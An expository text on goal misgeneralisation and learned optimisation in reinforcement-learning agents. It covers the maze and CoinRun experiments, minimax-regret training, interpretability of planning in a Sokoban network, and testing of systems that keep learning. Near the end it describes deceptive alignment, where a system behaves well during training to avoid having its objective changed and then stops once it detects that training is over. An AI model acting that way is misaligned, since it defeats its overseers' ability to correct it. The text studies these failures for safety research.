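
The training signal depends only on what a network does, so it can't distinguish two objectives that lead to the same actions. Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching cheese in a maze, and during training the cheese is always in the top left corner. A policy that goes to the cheese and one that goes to the corner earn the same reward in every training maze. If the cheese is somewhere else after training, the second policy still goes straight to the empty corner.

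A few mazes with the cheese elsewhere may not be enough to prevent this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses training that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average return. If the cheese is away from the corner in a fraction $\alpha$ of the mazes, the corner policy loses at most $\alpha$ in average return, so training can end with that policy whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it still scores at least 0.99.

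Their remedy is to minimise the policy's largest regret across all mazes, with regret measured as in GROOVE. The corner policy can have a regret close to 1 in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, however rare those mazes are. If training brings the largest regret to within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum, the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal for any mixture of the same mazes. This guarantee assumes that the policy observes the whole maze, that training can include the rare mazes, and that the reward is correct in them.

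Even informative training data may not determine what a learned algorithm aims at. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay makes it possible to tell that the reward comes from the lamp and not the button. But an agent that maximises button presses acts exactly like one that maximises light, so training does not favour either.

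### Experiments on goal misgeneralisation

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations. They use the term goal misgeneralisation for an agent that remains competent in a new environment but appears to pursue the wrong goal there. In each of these games, the agent learned one thing and the researchers then changed another:

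- In CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually skipped it and ran to the end.
- In a maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time.
- In another maze, only opening chests earned reward, and keys were scarce. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

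Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later tested smaller fractions in their own grid worlds. In the cheese maze, ordinary training failed until about 10% of the levels separated the two goals, whereas all the regret-based methods still worked at 1%. The most flexible method, with exact regret values, worked in all three environments at every non-zero fraction tested, down to one level in 100,000. Exact values are rarely available, and when the method had to estimate the best return from past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training on a version of the keys-and-chests game.

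The agents in both studies were trained with PPO, a hand-coded rule that people fully understand. An agent can therefore acquire an unintended goal even without a learned update rule.

### Adapting, planning and having an objective

These experiments show what agents do but reveal little about what happens inside them. It helps to separate the claims that an agent adapts in context, that it plans internally, and that it has a stable objective of its own.

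A network can adapt without comparing plans or representing an objective. In the 0.9/0.1 bandit, it could keep the running count $d$ and pull whichever arm is ahead. This is Bayes-optimal, but the network compares no plans and doesn't represent the total reward. Conjecture argues that ordinary RL training produces RL², and counts RL² as learned optimisation. But under the definition used by Hubinger and colleagues, adaptation alone doesn't make a network a learned optimiser.

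Sceptics can therefore accept all the results on in-context learning and still attribute them to learned heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues themselves thought heuristics more likely in most systems of 2019, because developers used far more computation to train a network than to run it. Researchers have to look inside the network to decide between the two explanations.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

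*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) did this for an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The agent is a recurrent network with three layers, each of which runs three times per move. It has no built-in model of the game or search procedure. To count as planning, the agent had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

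Bush and colleagues first trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to predict the agent's future moves from its activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. The predicted directions formed routes that grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and the agent dropped routes that turned out to be blocked. When they made the agent wait five moves, its plans became more accurate.

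They then changed the agent's plans in levels with a short and a long route, altering the activations to mark the short route as unused and the long one as the one to take. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route, with random changes for comparison.

| Layer changed | Agent's own route | Random change | Route of a box | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
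| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the agent acts on the plans, whereas the probes alone could have picked up information that it never uses. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) had also found that such an agent sometimes "paces" before acting, which gives its plan time to settle.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. The hidden state of their network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that matches the board. In a "right" channel, a high number on a square means that a box there will move right. Of the 96 channels, 59 are involved in paths. Erasing what these had stored from the previous step cut the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6%. Erasing what the other 37 had stored cut it by 10.5%, while erasing a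 random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3%.

The network's filters extend a path one square at a time from both ends. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it. When two directions compete on a square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by strengthening the filters by a factor of 1.4. The network, which had been trained on 10-by-10 boards, then solved a 40-by-40 level. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks.

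Heuristics alone no longer convincingly explain this agent's behavior. But the network's design suits the task, since it repeats its computation and uses a grid that matches the board. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a second type of network and a second game. They leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### The evidence for a stable objective

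Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call their network a mesa-optimiser with a learned value function. In their interpretation, the numbers in the path channels act as values for moves. Unlike the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every step, these values don't fall as a path gets longer. The network still tends to take short paths, but only because a short path usually connects a box to a target first. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two paths.

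The network clearly searches, but it is less clear whether it has an explicit objective, since some of its apparent preferences are side effects of how the search works. The experiments also didn't distinguish the goal of pushing boxes onto targets from other goals that would produce the same behaviour in Sokoban.

One maze-solving agent seems to have at least two goals, and its surroundings affect which one it pursues. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco's agents, which had trained in mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five squares. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Using three distances, including the distance to the cheese, they could predict its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always predicting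 the cheese.

Mini and colleagues also found 11 channels that track the cheese. Replacing these channels' activations with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the preferred move at the decision point in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising one of 32,768 activations often sent the agent towards a chosen spot, though some spots were hard to reach this way. So the agent represents a goal, but that goal only partly controls what it does.

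The distinction between pursuing an internal goal and following heuristics matters for predicting failures. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent plans with a biased idea of reward, better predictions of the world can make its behavior worse, because it pursues the wrong goal more competently. A collection of heuristics may instead stop working in a new environment. But the CoinRun agent missed the coin whether or not it had an internal goal.

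### Activations, update rules and code

An algorithm that runs in activations is the hardest of the three kinds to read, because it is mixed up with the policy. The Sokoban network is small and its activations are laid out like the game board, but Taufeeque and colleagues still could not interpret 21 of its 96 channels. A language model's activations have no such board to match.

A neural update rule is easier to isolate. People chose its inputs, so they know what each one means and can vary it to see how the output changes. This worked for LPO's penalty, which has only two inputs, and led to DPO's formula. It gets harder with more inputs, and *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that earlier learned optimisers usually have many inputs and complicated networks. Researchers know some of what DiscoRL's predictions encode but have no formula for its rule.

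Learned algorithms are easiest to read when they are written as code. A reader can work out from DQNReg's formula how far it lowers the estimates, though researchers had to measure how DQNClipped behaves. More importantly, understanding a learning rule isn't enough to understand the agents it trains. PPO's objective fits on one line, but a reader can't tell from it that an agent will run past a coin.

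### Checking a system that goes on learning

Developers usually test a system on many examples before release, but this can miss rare situations even if the system never changes. If one maze in a thousand separates the cheese from the corner, a test on 1,000 random mazes has a 37% chance of including no such maze. Searching for high-regret mazes would be more efficient, provided the tester can estimate the best possible return.

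If the system learns after release, the test also has to cover how it may change. Hubinger and colleagues point out that running a system for longer, or giving it more memory, changes the conditions it trained under. It might then discover a strategy that no short test would reveal. For example, EPG's loss for the hopping robot would have passed any test no longer than its meta-training.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" also describes a more extreme possibility, deceptive alignment. A system that can model its own training might behave well only to avoid having its objective changed, and stop once it detects that training is over, for example because it has more memory or runs for longer. In 2019 this was a theoretical argument, and the maze and Sokoban experiments don't test it.

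How developers should check a learned algorithm depends on where the learning takes place. RL² learns in its hidden state, so clearing that state restores the network they tested. They can limit how long it learns between resets and run their tests for at least that long. If an update rule changes the weights, each update produces a new network. Developers can save copies and repeat the tests, but approving the rule once doesn't cover every agent it will train.

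Tests of in-context learning have to cover histories as well as situations. In a two-armed bandit, each pull has four possible results (either arm can pay or not), so 20 pulls can produce about $10^{12}$ histories. If researchers could show that the network uses only the count $d$, they would need to check just 21 values.
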